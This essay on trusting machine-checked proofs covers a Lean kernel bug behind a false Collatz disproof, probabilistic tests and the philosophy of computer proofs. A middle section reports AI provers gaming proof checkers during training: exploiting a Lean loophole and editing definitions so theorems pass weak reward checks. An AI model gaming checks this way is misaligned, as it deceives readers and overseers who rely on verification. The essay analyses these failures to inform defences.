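The flawed Pentium got about 1 in 8.77 billion random divisions wrong. That low rate doesn't protect against someone who wants a wrong answer, because they can enter 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, which fails every time. A source that wants a checker to accept something false can likewise choose its inputs, so even a rare mistake in the checker matters if the source can find it.

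A source can find a bad proof that a checker accepts just by trying repeatedly, even if no one intends to deceive. Suppose an AI system attempts 10,000 problems and can really prove 100 of them, and a checker wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 bad proofs. If the system submits one proof per problem, the checker accepts 100 real proofs and about 10 bad ones. Now suppose the system submits up to 100 different proofs for each problem it can't solve, each with the same independent chance of being accepted. The checker will eventually accept a bad proof for about 940 of those problems, so only about 1 in 10 accepted proofs is real, even though the checker is just as accurate as before.

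### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about repeatedly changing a positive whole number, halving it if it is even and tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found an exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a repository of Lean code, produced with the help of AI, that seemed to disprove the conjecture. The code contained no "sorry" placeholders, and both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it. Kumar is a co-author of the verified proof assistant Candle. According to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post by two specialists who give their names as Max and Thomas, he used the bug as a cheeky way to launch a company that relies on Candle. The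 post adds that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could find the trick.

Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it as issue #14576. Lean's kernel dropped some parameters of certain nested inductive types without checking them, so a meaningless expression there could go undetected. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

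Nanoda did check those parameters, but it had an unrelated bug. De Moura explains in his account of the incident that it failed to verify the name of a type in one kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and nanoda's current version no longer had the bug, but the disproof had passed a week-old version. The meaningless expression was in a place that the official kernel didn't check, and it had a form that the old nanoda accepted.

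Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs came to light in the same month because models had become strong enough to find them. If the model had read the report, or if Breitner is right, the two discoveries had a common cause, even though the bugs had nothing in common.

This is why multiplying the checkers' error rates understates the risk. If each checker accepts one bad proof in a million by accident, and their errors are independent, both accept only one in a trillion. But Kumar's disproof passed both checkers, and would have passed every time anyone ran those versions. Testing the checkers for shared faults would not have revealed the problem, because their faults were different.

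A better calculation starts from the chance that an attacker can find a bug in each checker. Suppose 1 in 10 determined attackers can find a usable bug in the official kernel, and 1 in 10 can find one in nanoda. If the two abilities were unrelated, 1 in 100 attackers could defeat both. But an attacker whose AI model is good enough to break one checker can use the same model on the other, so the share who can defeat both could be much closer to 1 in 10.

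De Moura concludes that an independent checker is still worthwhile, since the attack needed two separate bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. His conclusion is fair, because an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. However, every public bug report also shows attackers how to fool anyone who hasn't updated.

### How likely an accepted disproof is to be real

Suppose Ruth thought at the start of July that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone would publish a true disproof of the Collatz conjecture that month, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone would publish a false one that Lean accepted. If she then hears that Lean has accepted a disproof, she should be only about 9% confident that it is true, because a false one was ten times as likely.

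Then she hears that nanoda accepted it too. If nanoda accepted bad proofs only by accident, one time in a million, this news would make her almost certain that the disproof was real. But suppose she thinks that half of the people who could fool Lean would make sure their proof also fooled nanoda. Then the odds against the disproof fall only from 10:1 to 5:1, and her confidence rises to about 17%.

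The same two checks would deserve far more trust if the claim were less surprising. If Ruth had put the chance of a real proof at 1 in 20, for a theorem most experts believed, and the chance of a false proof that Lean accepted still at 1 in 1,000, Lean's acceptance alone would make the odds 50 to 1 that the proof was real. Xena describes two opposite reactions to OpenAI's October papers. Some people think the papers with Lean code must be correct, and others think Lean's acceptance means little because Lean has had a soundness bug and AI systems will cheat. Both reactions leave out how plausible the theorem was beforehand.

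Ruth's figure of 1 in 1,000 depends on who is submitting proofs and what they have to gain, so it isn't a property of Lean. A false disproof of a famous conjecture attracts more attention than a false proof of a minor lemma, so false proofs of this kind are likely to cluster around the most exciting claims.

### Whether AI systems cheat without being asked

In March 2026 de Moura wrote that AI systems in training sometimes try to get false proofs accepted by exploiting bugs. In December Breitner wrote that he had not seen an agent do this unless someone explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts", in which a person made it look as if the agent had been sneaky.

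Some AI provers have found loopholes while being trained to get proofs accepted. In versions of Lean before 4.20, a command that searches the library for a suitable theorem could leave a gap in a proof without triggering the usual warning. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model from 2025, learned to exploit this bug, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify at least three of its published solutions that depended on it.

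A later audit found many more. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, gave the small version of this model up to 128 attempts at each of 659 competition problems, using a version of Lean that still had the bug. They printed the axioms behind every accepted proof, which exposes hidden gaps. When the model wrote one proof after another, it seemed to solve 18 problems, but only 10 of the solutions were real. With a search procedure guiding its attempts, it seemed to solve 44, and 25 were real. The search therefore produced more false proofs as well as more real ones, and the false share stayed a little over 40%. Two other models, from different developers, produced no proofs with hidden gaps.

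The clearest case comes from a model made by the Chinese company Meituan. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of accepted proofs jumped around the 80th step of training. The software that awarded the rewards checked that the code compiled and that the wording of the theorem was unchanged. But the model could edit everything around the theorem, including definitions and commands, and had found ways to make the theorem easy to "prove".

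The developers wrote a stricter check, went back to step 80 and resumed training with the new rewards. They then tested both versions of the model on the same 1,024 problems:

| | Passed the old checks | Also passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Model that had learned to cheat | 999 | 286 |
| Model trained with the stricter check | 702 | 499 |

The model that cheated scored far higher than the other model on the old checks and far lower on the stricter one. When the cheating model passed the old checks, it had a 29% chance of passing the stricter check, compared with 71% for the other model. The old checks were the same for both models, so no single error rate could describe them.

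These results support de Moura's general point, since nobody asked either model to cheat, and they are compatible with most of what Breitner reports. DeepSeek's model did exploit a bug in Lean, but the bug was outside the kernel, and anyone who printed the axioms would have noticed the gap. Meituan's model exploited weak checks that Meituan had built around Lean. Nobody has published a case in which an AI system found a bug in a proof assistant's kernel and used it without being asked. A false proof misleads its reader whether or not the model intended it to, but these cases don't show that the models had anything like a plan to deceive. Training rewarded whatever the software accepted, and a small model can learn a rewarded pattern without representing it as cheating.

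The public record may be incomplete, because most training happens inside companies. Max notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its Lean bugs by looking for them or found some when a model was cheating in training. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) attributes the discovery of at least three of them to adversarial testing, a deliberate search for weaknesses.

Max and Thomas both expect AI systems to cheat in Lean, but they have bet $256 on whether people will notice. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated proof of a significant result that passes comparator, experienced Lean programmers discuss it for at least 48 hours without finding a flaw, and it then turns out to be flawed. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Max argues that companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean, and that this kind of training keeps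 producing models that cheat.

Thomas, who writes and reviews the kind of code that such attacks use, thinks that exploits are fragile and easy to detect with a different kind of check. For instance, the Collatz disproof passed a faulty definition directly to the kernel. If someone writes the same definition as ordinary Lean source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. He also points out that the commands an attacker needs are distinctive enough to find with a text search. His case is strongest for short proofs. He concedes that his argument does not cover exploits buried in a huge amount of code, and models can now write 100 million lines.

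### True reports that mislead

A source can also mislead by leaving out results, like the person who showed that 2047 passes the Miller–Rabin test with base 2 but not that it fails with base 3. Such omissions can change the odds a lot. Suppose someone shows Ruth three genuine runs of the test on a large number, each with a different base, and the number passed all three.

Each pass with a random base has a Bayes factor of at least 4. If the source chose three bases at random and ran the test only three times, the combined factor is at least 64. Starting from even odds, Ruth should then be over 98% confident that the number is prime.

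But suppose the source ran the test with 20 random bases and showed Ruth only three passes. If the number is one of the worst non-primes, which pass a quarter of the time, it had a 91% chance of passing at least three of the 20 runs. The source could then show her the same evidence almost as easily for a non-prime as for a prime. The Bayes factor is only 1.1, so Ruth's confidence should rise from 50% to 52%.

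Even a slight suspicion of selective reporting greatly weakens the evidence. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the source picked the best three of 20 runs and a 90% chance that it reported everything, the Bayes factor for such a number falls from 64 to about 9.5. To raise it again, she has to find out how many runs there were or choose the bases herself.

### Which defences hold against an adversary

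A defence is useful against a hostile source if it works for every input, including the one the source would most like to use.

Fixing the formal statement beforehand is one such defence. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, shows what can happen without it. He deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, exploiting the fact that Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below 0. In effect, his version requires only two primes whose sum, minus the target number, is 0. The primes 3 and 3 meet this condition for every even number from 6 upwards, because 6 − 20, for example, comes out as 0. All six kernel checks on comparator's website correctly accepted the proof, since it does prove the statement he wrote. But when he tested 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers, they added up to the target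 only once. The trick would have failed if someone else had written the statement before he started.

Comparator's isolation stops a malicious program from tampering with the kernel, but it doesn't stop a proof from triggering a bug in the kernel itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug behind the Collatz disproof could be exploited even through comparator.

Verified checkers fill much of this gap because their correctness proofs cover rare inputs as well as common ones. According to de Moura, Lean's strictest setting runs them alongside a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory instead of returning a wrong answer.

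Random challenges work because the source can't prepare for them. If a program always ran the Miller–Rabin test with bases 2 and 3, a source could pass off 1,373,653 as prime every time, although it is 829 × 1,657. When the user picks two bases at random after seeing the number, a composite number has at most a 1 in 16 chance of passing both tests. Freivalds' test and interactive proofs give the same kind of guarantee.

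Random choice also helps a reader who can check only some of a source's claims. Suppose a source makes 1,000 claims, of which 10 are false, and Ruth has time to check 100. If she picks them at random, she has a 65% chance of catching at least one false claim, however carefully the source has hidden them. If the source suggests which 100 to check, she may well catch none.

A good reputation is much weaker protection. Ruth could test a source on 50 products that she can verify, but the test can't distinguish an honest source from one that gives false answers only when she can't check them. The risk of losing a good reputation can still deter a person from deception, but that risk depends on somebody eventually checking the claim.

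Running more copies of the same checker adds no evidence. A thousand computers running Lean's kernel from early July would all have accepted the Collatz disproof. The same applies to AI reviewers if the source can privately test its argument on the same model. The source can keep rewriting a bad proof until the model approves it, and a reader who then asks ten more copies will probably get ten more approvals.

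## Whether a machine's output gives mathematical knowledge

Suppose several programs have accepted a proof that nobody has read, and Ruth is rightly 99.99% sure of the theorem. She could still wonder whether she knows it in the same way as someone who has followed a proof. Philosophers have traditionally held that mathematical knowledge is a priori, meaning that its justification doesn't rest on observation or experiment, whereas Ruth's evidence is what she saw on a screen.

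Debate about whether a machine's output gives mathematical knowledge grew quickly after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem using about 1,200 hours of computer time. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point may have the same colour.

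### How Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem

The proof of the four-colour theorem is by contradiction. If some maps needed five colours, we could choose one with the fewest countries, and four colours would be enough for every map with fewer. The proof shows that this smallest map cannot exist.

If the map has a country with three neighbours, we can shrink that country to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the country, so the map doesn't need five colours.

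A country with four neighbours is harder to colour if they all have different colours, say red to the north, blue to the east, green to the south and yellow to the west. The northern neighbour forms a group with every country linked to it by a chain of red and green countries. If the group leaves out the southern neighbour, swapping red and green throughout the group turns the northern neighbour green and frees red for the country in the middle. If the group includes the southern neighbour, a chain of red and green countries separates east from west. Swapping blue and yellow on the eastern side then frees blue without changing the western neighbour.

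Alfred Kempe invented these swaps for his flawed 1879 proof. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so the only case left was a country with exactly five. But that case can require two swaps, and the first can disturb the countries that the second depends on.

Appel and Haken replaced this case with a long list of larger arrangements of countries, called configurations. They had to show that every map contains a configuration on the list, and that each configuration is "reducible", meaning that it can't occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. Together, these facts rule out such a map.

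For the first task, Appel and Haken gave each country a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours, so a country with five neighbours has a charge of 1 and one with seven has a charge of −1. Once the map is simplified somewhat, the charges always add up to 12. They then used rules that move charge between nearby countries without changing the total. Because the total is still 12, some country must have a positive charge at the end. They checked every arrangement of surrounding countries in which this could happen and found a configuration from the list in each.

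Wilson, in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, reports that Appel and Haken used 487 rules and examined about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand. The computer tested about 2,000 configurations for reducibility. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working full-time would need about five years to check its output for one of the harder configurations.

### From hand calculations to a formal proof

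The part of the proof done by hand was more open to error than the computer's part, which many mathematicians distrusted. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, quote Appel's recollection of an early talk at which the audience split by age. People over forty would not believe that a proof by computer could be correct, while those under forty would not believe it of a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations.

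The younger group had a point. Appel's daughter Laurel checked the 700 pages and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typing errors, and she corrected all but about 50 herself. Her father and Haken fixed the rest in five days, usually by replacing a faulty configuration with others. In the 1990s four other mathematicians tried to check the published proof and gave up after a week, mainly because of the hand calculations. They wrote their own proof, with 633 configurations and 32 rules, and used a computer for both parts because they thought it more reliable.

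Anyone could rerun the programs used to prove the four-color theorem, but Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* that this doesn't catch programmers' mistakes, the most common kind. In 2000 he set out to prove that part of the code was correct, using the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). He succeeded, but he could still have misstated what the code was supposed to do. He decided he could settle this only by formalizing the whole theorem, which he finished doing in 2005.

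Gonthier first proved that whenever a particular program for testing configurations returns "true", the configuration is reducible. Coq then ran the program as part of checking the proof. The largest configurations involve about 20 million cases each, but with this general theorem, each configuration's formal proof takes only a couple of lines.

Referees had a similar experience with the Kepler conjecture on packing equal balls. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof with 250 pages of notes and 3 gigabytes of code, data and results. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who spent years on it. According to Cambridge University Press, they checked many parts carefully and found no errors, but lacked the time and energy to check everything. In 2003 they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct.

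In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), Hales recalls that full publication took nearly eight years, and that he began a formal proof out of frustration, to bypass the referees. The journal adopted a policy that lets referees examine an author's precautions against computer errors instead of checking the computer part line by line. In American Scientist's *The Proof Is in the Packing*, the mathematician Robert Connelly suggests that checking Hales's work might be more like replicating an experiment than reading a proof. Hales and a large team completed the formal version, which has about 500,000 lines, in 2014.

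### Whether a computer proof is an experiment

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem had brought experiments into mathematics. On his account, a traditional proof convinces people, is surveyable (a person can read and check it from start to finish), and could be written in a formal language. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalizable, but not surveyable. It replaces a proof of the key lemma with a report that a machine has checked it. Secco and Pereira quote him as saying that confidence in the machine depends on "a complex set of empirical factors", and he therefore concluded that this was the first theorem people knew only through experience.

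He supported this with a story about mathematicians on Mars, among them a genius named Simon, who at first publishes ordinary proofs and later only announces results. The others come to trust him so much that they write "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although we have better evidence that computers are reliable. His comparison fits a language model that outputs a theorem without a proof even better than it fits Appel and Haken's program.

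In 1980 Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. If a good mathematician writes a proof that Teller can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is a computer's. This is a good answer to the claim that computers have changed what a proof is, but it doesn't explain how someone who can't follow the proof knows the theorem, which is the harder part of Tymoczko's challenge.

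Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that if Tymoczko was right about computers, much traditional proof also depends on empirical evidence. When Ruth multiplies 738 by 467 on paper, her confidence in the answer depends on her having carried the digits correctly and on the written figures not having changed. Detlefsen and Luker accepted that calculation brings something empirical into a proof, but denied that Appel and Haken's work was new in this respect. Their argument shows that whether a proof is a priori or empirical doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine does the calculation. It leaves open whether Ruth's knowledge of the product is a priori or empirical.

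Part of the disagreement comes from the word "survey". Secco and Pereira borrow a distinction between local surveyability, where someone can check every step, and global surveyability, where someone can understand why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof lacks the local kind, but readers can understand why a list with the two required properties would be enough. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that some proof languages, including one for Isabelle, are designed to be legible, so people can survey some formal proofs.

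The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know such a theorem only a posteriori, or partly through experience. But he thought that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. His view separates whether a justification is empirical from how strong it is, two questions that the early debate tended to confuse. A justification can be empirical and very strong, or a priori and weak, as when a tired student works through a long proof.

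### Relying on a computer as one relies on memory

Tyler Burge begins his defense of the a priori view with memory. A reader on the last page of a long proof no longer has the first page in mind, and only remembers having checked it. In *Content preservation*, Burge (1993) notes that Descartes thought knowledge from long deductions could still be demonstrative, although errors are more likely in them than in direct insight. Burge agrees, but sets aside the question of certainty.

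On Burge's view, memory only keeps an earlier judgment available, without adding a premise such as "my memory is reliable" to the proof. It is "purely preservative" and so "constitutes no element in a justification", as he puts it in a passage quoted in Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* Burge says the same about testimony. A listener has to hear the words, but Christensen (1997) explains that for Burge this only causes the belief and is not part of its justification. In 1998 Burge extended the view to computers, arguing that a person may accept a computer's output without first gathering evidence that the computer is reliable, as long as they have no reason to doubt it. Wong similarly argues that experience only gives people access to the a priori justification that a computer proof provides.

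The comparison with memory is weakest when Ruth uses the calculator without first doing the calculation herself. Her memory of a lemma preserves a judgment she once made, but she has never judged that 738 × 467 is 344,646, so the calculator has no judgment of hers to preserve. Burge has to treat the calculator more like a person who passes on their own reasoning, and it's not obvious that a calculator reasons.

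Burge's view could also change how confident Ruth should be in a program's output, though in practice it rarely should. Suppose a new, untested program reports that an enormous number is prime. On Tymoczko's view, Ruth needs evidence that the program is reliable before she accepts this. On Burge's view, she may accept it if she has no reason for doubt. But she nearly always has a reason, because new programs often have bugs and very large primes are rare. Once she takes this into account, she should give the report the same odds of being true on either view.

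Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord defended the a priori view in 2007 without relying on Burge's account of testimony, which they found implausible. They distinguished finding a proof from checking it. Software of any complexity can find the proof, because the justification comes from a small, simple checker. The checker follows rules that a person could follow with enough time, paper and patience. They concluded that its result gives much the same kind of justification as reading a proof.

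The history of the four-colour theorem illustrates this distinction. Wilson reports that Appel and Haken recalled their early search program using strategies "far more clever than those we would have tried". The proof depends only on whether the final list has the two properties, so it doesn't matter how the program found the list. But no one has enough time and patience to follow all the checker's steps, so Ruth still has to assume that the machine did what a patient person would have done. Arkoudas and Bringsjord make this assumption much smaller without removing it, which affects how strongly to believe the result.

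Mark McEvoy argued in 2008 that computer proofs are a priori even if nobody can survey them. He rejected the objections that computers can make errors, that we have to trust them, and that running a program is an experiment. Mikkel Willum Johansen and Morten Misfeldt replied in 2016 that his defence fails and that computers give a posteriori knowledge, although they thought earlier arguments for this conclusion had serious flaws.

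Both sides are partly right, because they may be describing different things. The computer's method is deductive, and a hardware fault doesn't make it experimental. But Ruth's reasons for thinking the computer carried it out correctly include facts about a physical machine. Whether her knowledge is a priori depends on whether those facts are part of her justification or only conditions for having it.

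If Ruth thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the report is wrong, she should be 99.99% sure that it is right on both Tymoczko's view and Burge's. Tymoczko would treat the chance of error as uncertainty about one of her premises, while Burge would treat it as a possible reason to give up her belief.

Swart (1980), who had worked on a rival proof of the four-colour theorem, argued that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. He also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem, which would show readers that a result needs more checking without settling what kind of knowledge it is.

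### Opaque models and transparent checkers

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, extend Burge's view to language models. They call a computation "mathematically transparent" to people who could in principle describe what it is doing at any moment and how. Appel and Haken's program was transparent to its creators, so Duede and Davey regard it as carrying out the creators' own reasoning by machine, and its output as giving them a priori knowledge.

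A neural network, the kind of program behind language models, isn't transparent in this sense. Duede and Davey imagine one that has learned from examples to recognise maps that need only four colours. It has never made a mistake, and it approves every map on Appel and Haken's list. Duede and Davey accept that this would be strong evidence, but not that it would give mathematical knowledge. They compare the network to Burge's example of a genius who has an excellent record but gives explanations nobody can follow.

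If a network writes out a formal proof of a theorem and a transparent checker accepts it, Duede and Davey think that people can know the theorem a priori, even if no human could ever read the proof. The network's opacity doesn't matter because the knowledge comes from the checker.

They mistakenly write that Appel and Haken's computer had to show that each map on the list needs only four colours. It had to show that each configuration is reducible, which is much more work. This doesn't harm the argument, because Appel and Haken understood the test for reducibility as well as they understood the test for four-colouring.

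The transparency requirement is a bigger problem. Burge and his followers let people rely on memory, but nobody can describe how their brain retrieves a lemma. If opacity disqualifies a neural network, it seems to disqualify memory too. Duede and Davey could reply that memory returns reasoning that the person once followed, while a network's answer was never anyone's reasoning. That reply is sensible, but it depends on the origin of the belief, not on transparency.

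Transparency also depends on the person. Lean's kernel is much more transparent to its developers than to Ruth, who has never seen the code. She has to rely on their testimony about what it does, so on this account she has a priori knowledge only if testimony can pass it on. The developers can also be mistaken. They were wrong about what the kernel checked until the Collatz disproof exposed a bug in it. Duede and Davey accept that later evidence can overturn an a priori justification, and this would be an example.

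Even someone who doesn't care whether mathematical knowledge is a priori has a reason to prefer a transparent program. The imagined network's perfect record might not carry over to the maps on Appel and Haken's list if those are harder than the test maps. If people understand a program's method, they can try to prove that it works for every map. If they succeed, the choice of test maps matters much less.

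### Probabilistic tests and what a reader can check

Mathematicians accept the four-colour theorem, but they don't accept repeated passes of the Miller–Rabin test as a proof that a number is prime. Don Fallis argued in 1997 that they have no reason based on knowledge or evidence for rejecting the test. If the computer works, a non-prime is far less likely to pass 64 rounds with random bases than a long human proof is to contain a mistake. Mathematicians also accept proofs with gaps and proofs that nobody can survey, so neither certainty nor completeness explains why they reject the test.

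Kenny Easwaran argued in 2009 that acceptable proofs have a property he calls transferability. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced of the theorem by considering only the steps in the text, without trusting the author about anything else. Suppose a paper lists 64 bases and reports that a number passed a primality test with each. An expert can confirm the passes by repeating the calculations. But their value as evidence depends on whether the author chose the bases at random and reported every run, which the expert can't find out from the paper.

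The expert can choose new bases and run the test again. This would convince the expert, but someone who read a written account of it would be in the same position the expert was in before. By contrast, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, published the programs behind their new proof of the theorem. Some of their lemmas state that a particular program returns a particular output for a given input. A reader who runs the program has the same evidence as the researchers.

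Fallis is right about the person who runs the test, whose confidence can match the numbers, but Easwaran is right about everyone else. Unlike the dispute over the a priori, this disagreement affects how confident readers should be in the result, especially if the author might want to mislead them. As in the earlier example, an author who runs the test many times and reports only the passes can make them nearly worthless as evidence. An author can't select results this way with a proof that involves no random choices.

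### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

The mathematician William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and that proofs matter because they contribute to it. He thought the proof of the four-colour theorem was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true and the proof didn't help them much, and that doubts about the theorem's truth had little to do with the controversy.

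Ian Stewart had the same complaint. Wilson quotes him as writing that the answer looks like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because the proof gives no reason why a suitable list of configurations should exist. In *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026), Cook writes that everyone is satisfied that the theorem is true, but that no proof yet lets a human reader see why. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) cites this kind of dissatisfaction as a reason mathematicians return to problems they have already solved.

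Using computers can also add to mathematical understanding. When Gonthier formalized the four colour theorem, writing out every step forced him to look for simplifications, and he was surprised to find new mathematics as a result. The new proof by Inoue and colleagues uses more than 8,200 configurations, far more than Appel and Haken's, and its programs need a couple of hours on a machine with 256 processor cores. But it also shows that the number of places where one can simplify the colouring problem in a large map grows in proportion to the size of the map. The older proofs guaranteed only one such place.

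This leads to a faster way to colour maps. The time for a map with n countries grows roughly as n log n instead of n². With a million countries, that is about 50,000 times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors. Inoue and colleagues wrote their proof for people to read, except for the steps that programs carry out, and it has no formal version. Gonthier's proof is therefore better evidence that the theorem is true, but the new one explains more about maps.

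Benjamin Friedman discusses understanding in Proofs and Prompts, his response to OpenAI's papers of October 2026. He believes theorems that Lean has checked, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. He illustrates the kind of conviction he values with an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will fail, and the failure will convince them that it can't happen. Friedman thinks that Lean mechanizes a sceptical attitude mathematicians need, but that its certificate is a poor substitute for a person's own scepticism.

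Relying on Lean is an unusual kind of appeal to authority, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, use a different kernel or examine a single step. Nobody can do that with a referee's opinion. But most people won't repeat the check, and Friedman's description is fair for them, as it is for much of ordinary mathematics. Nesterov (2026) writes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that he knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article whose proofs strictly follow the formal definition of a proof. Readers therefore have to trust authors to some extent, and mathematicians constantly use theorems whose proofs they haven't studied. By Friedman's standard, they don't know those theorems. That is a possible way to use "know", but we would then need another word for the well-supported beliefs that most mathematical work depends on.

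Hales cares more that mathematics is consistent and that it supports science and civilization with "unparalleled reliability". An engineer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true but doesn't need to understand the proof. Hales and Friedman emphasise different purposes of mathematics, but they could still agree on how likely a theorem is to be true once Lean has checked it.

Understanding a proof can still affect how confident a reader should be in the theorem. A reader who follows the proof may notice that a definition has made the theorem too easy, which a kernel can't detect. Understanding helps a lot when nobody has audited a new theorem's formal statement, and even more when a paper has no formal proof. It would add very little for a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where there would be little doubt about either the formal statement or the proof.

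Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asks whether anyone will ever understand that proof. The answer hardly matters to someone who only wants to use the hypothesis. But a number theorist who hoped the proof would suggest how to solve related problems may care more about understanding the proof than about the truth of the hypothesis, which most mathematicians already believed.
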